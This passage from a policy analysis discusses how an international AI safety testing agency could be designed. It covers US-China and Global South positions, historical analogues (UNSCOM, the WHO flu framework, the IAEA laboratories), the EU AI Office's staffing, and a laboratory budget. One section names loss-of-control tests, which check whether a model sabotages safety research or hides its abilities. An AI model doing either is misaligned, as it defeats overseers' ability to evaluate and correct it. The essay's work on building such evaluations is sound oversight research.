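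One analyst expected WAICO to replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for working with other countries on AI safety (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). But CnAISDA held its July meeting two days after the WAICO signing, so China seems to be using both for now.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed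 on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Three days earlier the US had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China had objected.

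Exchanging best practices requires much less cooperation than joint testing, since neither side has to reveal a model, a test question or a score, but it could still help an agency. For example, if American and Chinese testers agreed on how to choose a token limit, the agency could adopt their rule, which would be hard to dismiss as Western.

The US and Chinese governments disagree about wider arrangements. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that China's ambassador in Washington invited the US to join WAICO shortly before the summit. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments may deal with the most serious risks between themselves, which would leave other countries out. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General,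 argued against this kind of exclusion in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

### The Global South is not one bloc

The table compares eight countries' participation in the Network, the September call and WAICO. The call asks for trusted evaluation in every region, but most of the developing countries that signed it have no seat in the forum where the institutes work out their methods.

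| Country | In the Network | Signed the September call | Founding member of WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Apparently not | No |
| Brazil | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | No |

"Apparently not" means that Hindustan Times did not name the country among the signatories at the launch. As an Indian newspaper, it would very likely have named India's prime minister if he had signed.

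India seems to prefer working with other governments one at a time. It announced its own AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, and Britain says it will develop safety standards with India, among other countries. Rivalry with China probably helps explain India's absence from WAICO. India also has a particular reason to want a place in the Network. Members tested safeguards in Telugu, which tens of millions of people in India speak, without an Indian institute taking part, and India would probably rather run such a test itself than receive the result.

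According to Forum Macao, which promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries, Brazil has chosen the Chinese-led body, whose aims include a stronger voice for the Global South and fairer access to AI. The Network has no Latin American member, and its multilingual exercise covered neither Portuguese nor Spanish. If tests found that a model refuses dangerous requests in English, French and Japanese, a Brazilian regulator would learn rather little about the version Brazilians use.

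South Africa signed both the call and the WAICO agreement, so it evidently sees no need to choose between them. Kenya also signed the call, and it is the only Network member on SESEC's list of WAICO members. Kenya's institute has some practical experience from the Network's exercises. Brazil and South Africa did not take part in those exercises, so there is less evidence of what they could do.

All four countries belong to the Group of 77, a negotiating bloc of more than 130 developing countries at the UN. So do Indonesia and Singapore. The bloc's members can agree that they want more AI capacity, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on this by consensus. But we can't tell from a joint demand for training and equipment whose test results Kenya or India would believe. The agency should negotiate whose results to accept with each country separately, or perhaps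 by region.

### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The UN's inspections in Iraq show how an organisation can lose credibility by borrowing staff. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them. This made sense because very few people outside governments knew how to recognise a weapons programme. The inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons.

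In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying. They had left the country in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back.

A year later the Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors as UN staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them the commission's findings in return. Iraq still kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, partly because of the spying and partly because it wanted an end to sanctions. The spying gave Iraq an argument that other governments could take seriously.

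Pooled testing would put an AI agency in UNSCOM's position. If the agency asked a hacking specialist on loan from AISI to test an unreleased DeepSeek model, the specialist might find a way to make the model leak its users' data. The Chinese government would assume that the British government would hear of it, and then the US government. China would therefore have good reason to refuse the test even if the specialist were honest.

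If the agency ever gets unreleased Chinese models, it should therefore let only testers it directly employs and pays work on them. Staff on loan could work on open-weight models, which their governments can download and study anyway. The agency should also follow Blix's rule and accept information from governments without giving them findings in return.

Independent staff would not guarantee that powerful states listened to the agency. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq, but the US and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway, and nobody found any afterwards.

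### What Indonesia wanted for its viruses

Indonesia was among the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, and it sent virus samples to the WHO's influenza laboratories. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia would have had to buy the vaccine, if it could get any. In early 2007 the government said it would stop sharing samples.

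Other governments reasonably objected that missing samples could delay the first warning of a pandemic. Indonesia also had a point about fairness, and in May 2011 the WHO's members adopted a framework that addressed both concerns. Under it, countries quickly share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts promising something in return, such as part of their output during a pandemic, and companies that use the WHO's network pay an annual contribution.

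An AI agency could easily recreate Indonesia's grievance. Kenyan experts might write fraud tasks and grade Kiswahili answers, and an American developer might use the results to improve a model that it then sold in Kenya. If Kenya got only a mention in the report, it would have little reason to help again.

But most developing countries have less bargaining power than Indonesia had. Only Indonesia could supply its virus strains, whereas a developer can hire Kiswahili speakers. Reports of AI incidents in a country's banks and hospitals would be harder to replace, so they may be its best bargaining tool. The agency should settle the terms before anyone has cause to withhold such reports. A country that contributed to a test might get the full results for its languages, money to pay its graders, and free access to the model for its institute. Developers that used the material would help pay for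 this. Warnings about serious incidents should be exempt from these terms, because a four-year negotiation like the WHO's would delay them too long.

### Can Britain be an honest broker?

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made his case at the UN in September 2026. According to Business Standard, he told business leaders that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Politico, compares Burnham's plan to Gordon Brown's use of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards.

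Britain has some claim to the role. It invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia all signed the declaration. The G20 also gives Burnham a forum that already includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Few other forums that Britain chairs include all four.

China has good reasons to doubt British test results, though. The September hold showed that the White House could keep new American models from AISI. AISI also co-signed the Kimi K3 assessment, which left most of the American models unnamed. To Beijing, this must look like two allies comparing a rival's model with their friends' models. Some governments will also remember 2002, when Britain presented its intelligence on Iraqi weapons with more certainty than the evidence justified. Enikos describes Burnham's aim as uniting the rich countries around common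 standards, which is unlikely to appeal to most of WAICO's members.

AISI's credibility depends on what it finds. If it reported that an American model was dangerous, even China would have little reason to doubt it, because Britain would be embarrassing an ally and risking its own access to American models. China could easily dismiss a finding that a Chinese model was dangerous or that an American one was safe. So an agency that relied on AISI alone would be least convincing on Chinese models, where it would most need to convince the Chinese government.

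Britain could reasonably broker agreement on methods, where it has expertise and others can check its work for themselves. The agency needs other institutes besides AISI to put their names to its results. Singapore is a good candidate because it has managed large joint tests and has not joined WAICO but still attends meetings in Shanghai. Kenya has fewer testers but belongs to both camps' institutions. Britain could also improve its own standing, without giving up much, by refusing to sign another assessment that names a Chinese model but not the American ones.

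### Terms the agency could offer

The third column of this table is a guess, based on what these governments have joined and what they have asked for.

| Term | What a country would gain | Who might value it most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats in test design | A say in what counts as dangerous | South Africa, Kenya | Members will disagree about risk |
| Access to raw data | The means to recheck a score | China, India | Some logs contain working attacks |
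| Regional laboratories | Skills and equipment that stay in the region | Brazil, Kenya, South Africa | Closed models may never reach them |
| Reciprocal testing | Proof that every country's models face the same test | China | The US would not let Chinese testers use its closed models |

Seats in test design are easy to offer, but they would slow the work. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes how countries' different risk thresholds affected Japan and the UK's joint testing of language models in different languages. Japan and the UK are close partners, and a group that included Iran, Brazil and Norway would disagree about far more, particularly political speech. The agency could let each region add its own questions to a common core and report the two scores separately, so that a dispute over whether a model should criticise a government wouldn't delay a finding about hacking.

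Raw data would do more than a seat at the agency to persuade a government that doubts a test result and has testers capable of checking it. The agency can hardly give every member the logs of a working attack, especially if it admits states that the US regards as enemies. But it could share all the data from tests of open models on simulated networks that no real organisation uses. For more dangerous tests, a member could send an expert to read the logs on the agency's premises.

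A regional laboratory in São Paulo or Nairobi would come closest to meeting the September call. American export controls could block its access to closed models, as they could AISI's, so it should begin with open models and regional languages. It must also be able to run whole tests. If the institutes in London and Singapore ran the models and wrote the conclusions, and the laboratory only graded answers, the region would again be supplying samples for others to interpret.

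Reciprocal testing looks like the term most worth offering China, and it could be tried on open-weight models without a licence or a developer's consent. AISI and a CnAISDA member such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory could each test Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Singapore could choose the test settings, and Kenya could grade any answers that need human judgement. Both laboratories would publish their scores for both models, with full logs and the developers' names.

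Such a trial would not give anyone access to a closed model, and the American government might dislike even this much cooperation with a Chinese laboratory. But if the two laboratories reported similar figures, China would find it harder to call the method biased when the agency later used it on another Chinese model. If each laboratory scored its own side's model as safer, testers in India or Brazil could look for the reason in the public logs from both.

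## Deciding what to own and what to borrow

Britain and China could arrange a joint trial on open models without an agency. An agency that tests new models all year has to decide which work its own staff should do and which to leave to AISI, CAISI and the other institutes. Developers have to supply the models either way, but the agency can choose which governments' cooperation it needs, and for what.

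### Pooled, in-house and mixed testing

Pooled testing can start almost at once. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, using people and tests they already had. Experts are so scarce that an agency hiring its own would probably take some from the institutes it wanted as partners.

In-house testing gives the agency independence, because no ministry can recall the agency's own staff. It also lets the agency keep knowledge that borrowed testers would take home with them, such as why they raised a token limit or which machine fault spoiled an earlier score.

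Mixed testing has some of the advantages of owning a laboratory and some of those of using national institutes, but the agency has to pay for the laboratory as well as for people to assign work to the institutes, compare their results and negotiate with their governments.

| | Pooled | In-house | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | Months | One to three years | Months for borrowed work, years for the rest |
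| Yearly cost to the agency | Lowest, since host states pay most testers | About $13 million for a small laboratory | The laboratory plus coordination |
| Recruitment | A few coordinators | Hard | Hard, but for fewer posts |
| Security | Host states provide premises and clearances | The agency protects everything itself | Weapons material can stay with host states |
| Speed | Fast, unless a government needs its testers elsewhere | Fast once running, but for few models | Slower when two teams have to compare results |
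| Access to closed models | Through the institutes' agreements | Through the agency's own agreements | Through either |
| What survives a host state's exit | The other institutes' work | The agency's staff, tests and data | The same, plus the other institutes' work |

The estimate of one to three years for an in-house laboratory is based on two recent cases. About a year after it launched, AISI published a joint test of an unreleased model. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office took longer to set up, and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. An agency whose members all want a share of the jobs would probably move at closer to the EU's pace.

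### How the IAEA divides the work

The IAEA has long combined its own laboratories with borrowed ones. It collects samples of the nuclear material that states declare, as well as environmental samples that its inspectors wipe from surfaces. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) explains that the IAEA's own laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples but has capacity for at most 20% of the environmental ones. The rest go to a network of 25 laboratories, which belong to 12 member states and the European Commission.

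The IAEA receives and screens every swipe sample at Seibersdorf before it divides the analysis among laboratories, so it has its own record of what it sent to each one.

Relying on the network has slowed the work. Over a decade, the number of environmental samples rose from about 300 to 600 a year, while the network barely grew. By 2024 the average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019, mainly because the partner laboratories couldn't handle more. Adding a laboratory takes two to five years. An AI agency that borrowed most of its testers could face similar queues, and a month's delay would often mean that results arrived after a model's launch.

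Host states pay for part of this system. UKNNL (2026), which runs one of Britain's two accredited laboratories, values the country's contribution between 2021 and 2024 at over £5 million across more than 35 tasks. SRNL's *Network of Analytical Laboratories* lists 26 laboratories, seven of them American. If the US left, the IAEA would lose about a quarter of its partners but could still analyse nearly all its nuclear material at Seibersdorf.

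*Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016) describes the IAEA's modernisation of its safeguards laboratories between 2009 and 2015 as the largest capital project in its history. The IAEA says the project finished on time and on budget, at €77.16 million against a final ceiling of €80.82 million, but it had earlier hoped to provide the minimum capability for €65.9 million. When the main building was complete in 2013, the IAEA still had to fund and build much of the infrastructure for safe operation, including security. An AI agency should include security in its first budget, or it may end up with a finished laboratory that no developer will trust with a model.

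Eighteen member states gave €56.08 million of the €77.16 million voluntarily. A separate renovation of eight Seibersdorf laboratories, which work on subjects such as food and health, cost about €94 million, according to the IAEA's *Seibersdorf Facilities and Laboratories*. The IAEA says that 52 states and other donors gave nearly €69 million of this. Voluntary money covered about 73% of the cost of each project. An agency may therefore have to ask its members to pay for a laboratory meant to make it less dependent on them.

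### The EU's attempt to build and buy testers

The EU's AI Office is probably the closest existing model for an AI agency with its own testers, because it works for 27 countries. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand access to frontier models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). This power would not help with a model that a developer withheld from Europe altogether.

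Reports differ on how many people the AI Office has for this work. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes an official reply that put over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff in the safety unit. By late July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit and tportal counted 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) then reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. AP may have been counting the unit's existing staff, since the numbers are so close.

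Either way, the office has far fewer staff than some outsiders think it needs. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office planned in November 2025 to hire 53 more people, but few of them would be testing frontier models, since the jobs were in centralised enforcement and a scheme for trying out AI products under supervision (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

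Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blames low pay and slow procedures. In 2025 the office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading developers could earn over $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Applicants also had to be EU citizens. AISI could hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts, and at least two people left the AI Office for AISI that year. An international agency could recruit more widely than the EU, but should resist any rule that reserves testing jobs for nationals of particular countries.

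The AI Office has turned to contractors for much of the technical work. Its tender was worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover different dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the last covers software and cloud support for testing agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the European Commission asks for new tests that are private to it. It can presumably keep using them after the contractors leave. An AI agency should insist on the same right.

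A group led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the contract lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has three years to provide threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). One of its partners, SecureBio (2026), says it had already won a CAISI contract for biological evaluations. Two institutes that look independent could therefore repeat the same contractor's mistake. An agency comparing their results should check who built each test as well as who ran it.

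AISI, with its much larger staff, also contracts out work. In July 2025 it hired Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities, under a £5 million contract (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). The contract drew 18 bids, so an agency with money could probably find contractors.

### What a small laboratory might cost

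Suppose the agency sets up a laboratory with 20 technical staff and five security staff. Each technical employee spends 500 hours a year running tests and the rest of the time building new ones and reading logs. The laboratory would supply 10,000 testing hours a year, as many as the departing institute supplied in the earlier example of a $100 million agency.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
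| Staff | 25 people at $120,000, plus half as much again for pensions, travel and administration | $4.5 million |
| Use of closed models | 20 models, five tests of each, 42 attempts per test, 100 million tokens per attempt, $5 per million tokens | $2.1 million |
| Computers for open models | 80 AI chips, rented all year at $3 an hour each | $2.1 million |
| Contractors who build tests | A third of the EU's €9.08 million | $3.6 million |
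| Secure premises | 500 square metres at €9,000 each, spread over ten years | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $12.8 million |

The salary is the top of the AI Office's advertised range. The contractors' figure assumes that all six EU lots run for three years, as the weapons lot does, and the table converts euros at $1.18. The price of the premises is based on an IAEA centre for nuclear security training. That centre cost €18 million for 2,000 square metres, plus contributions in kind, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA unveils nuclear security training centre*. It is only a rough guide, because an AI laboratory would need different equipment. The agency would have to pay the full $5.3 million for the premises at the start. The prices for tokens and chips are round guesses.

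The total is at least plausible, since it falls between the two estimates of CAISI's funding and is about a seventh of AISI's budget. But it could easily be higher. The laboratory would need about $28 million a year if the agency had to pay $300,000 to attract each employee and tokens cost $25 per million.

Even that would not cover protecting a closed model's weights from a foreign intelligence service. The laboratory should therefore use closed models on the developers' servers and send staff to the developers' premises when a test requires access to the weights.

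Free software such as AISI's Inspect would help the laboratory get started. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use Inspect. The laboratory could keep using its copy even if Britain left the agency.

### Which tests would disappear

The case for a laboratory depends on which tests the agency would lose without one. The table gives the number of institutes that have publicly shown they can do each kind of test, and the number left when each host state is removed in turn. For cyber, it counts only institutes with experience beyond the public hacking tasks in the Network's exercises. It may miss abilities that institutes have not made public.

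| Kind of test | Institutes now | If the UK leaves | If the US leaves | If Singapore leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cyber | 2 (UK, US) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Biological | 2 (UK, US) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 1 (UK) | None | 1 | 1 |
| Multilingual | 5 (Australia, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If Australia, France, Japan or South Korea left instead, four institutes could still run multilingual tests. If Canada, Kenya or the EU left, none of the numbers would change, but without Kenya the agency would lose its Kiswahili graders.

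Britain's exit would do the most damage. The agency would have no institute with a public record of testing for loss of control, including whether a model sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It would depend on CAISI alone for advanced cyber and biological tests. It might also lose The Last Ones, a cyber test that belongs to AISI, so CAISI might need a new one.

The EU could fill some of these gaps. If its contractors deliver, the AI Office would add one institute to each of the first three rows, and loss-of-control testing would then continue even if Britain left.

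The agency would have fewer institutes to rely on if the US stayed a member but denied foreigners access to a closed American model. Only CAISI could test that model, so the agency would have one institute for both cyber and biology tests. It would have none with a record in testing for loss of control, or in testing safeguards across languages, since CAISI's published work in several languages has mostly concerned censorship and propaganda. If the US also left the agency, it would have no institute for any of the four kinds of test.

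No Network institute is known to have tested an unreleased closed Chinese model, so if China withheld such a model, the agency would start with nobody to test it. The table's figures for open-weight models would stay the same whatever the developer's government did.

### If the laboratory can't get the models

An in-house laboratory would not have helped with the withheld American model, since its staff would be foreigners too. Critics could fairly say that the agency would be spending $13 million a year on people who might have to wait, like everyone else, for closed models to be released.

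But the laboratory could do much of its work without anyone's permission. It could test open-weight models, which are not far behind the best closed ones, and many closed models from the day they go on sale. It could also reread the national institutes' logs and build new tests. If Britain recalled its testers while the US still allowed access, the laboratory could go on testing American models under the agency's own agreements. And when a government lifted a hold, as the White House did in October 2026, an existing laboratory could start work that week, while a new one would need at least a year.

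A better objection is that the money might do more elsewhere. The laboratory would cost more than CAISI's regular appropriation, and the same sum could probably pay for a large expansion of Singapore's institute. The expansion would be quicker and would give the agency a second team experienced in managing large tests. But Singapore's government could later call that team away, leaving the agency with only the data and tests it had kept. The agency therefore has good reason to pay for a second institute first, as long as it already owns the few things it could not replace.

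### What to keep in the agency's hands

The agency has most reason to own the raw data. If AISI stopped cooperating, the agency could hire other people to design tests, but it couldn't recreate the logs of a model that the developer had since withdrawn. Storing the logs is cheap. The laboratory in the example would run 4,200 attempts on closed models a year, using up to 420 billion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is at most 1.7 terabytes of text, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Guarding the logs costs more, which is another reason to leave those of weapons tests with the host state.

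Choosing the tests comes next, because settings such as the token limit can change the result so much. About ten people could choose the tests and look after the data. They would cost $1.8 million a year at the rates in the table, or less than 2% of a $100 million budget. The agency could hire them before it had a laboratory or access to any closed model.

The agency should then repeat a sample of the institutes' results itself, which is the best reason to build a laboratory. Suppose an institute tests 20 models and misreports five of them. If the agency picks four at random, it has a 72% chance of picking at least one misreported result. If the institute misreports only one, the chance falls to 20%, so the agency should also repeat any result that looks odd. The institutes must not know beforehand which results the agency will choose.

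The laboratory should start with tests for loss of control, because the agency could have no one to run them if a single institute withdrew. Its staff could practise on open models, and most of this work requires no secret knowledge of weapons. Advanced cyber tests could follow. Multilingual testing can stay with the national institutes, which have the fluent speakers, and if one institute left, the others could cover its work.

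The agency should borrow specialist weapons tests, because the states that host the institutes already have the cleared staff and the experts' secret answers. This leaves it dependent on AISI and CAISI for biological tests, so it should press the EU to become a third source, with some questions from a contractor that doesn't also work for CAISI.
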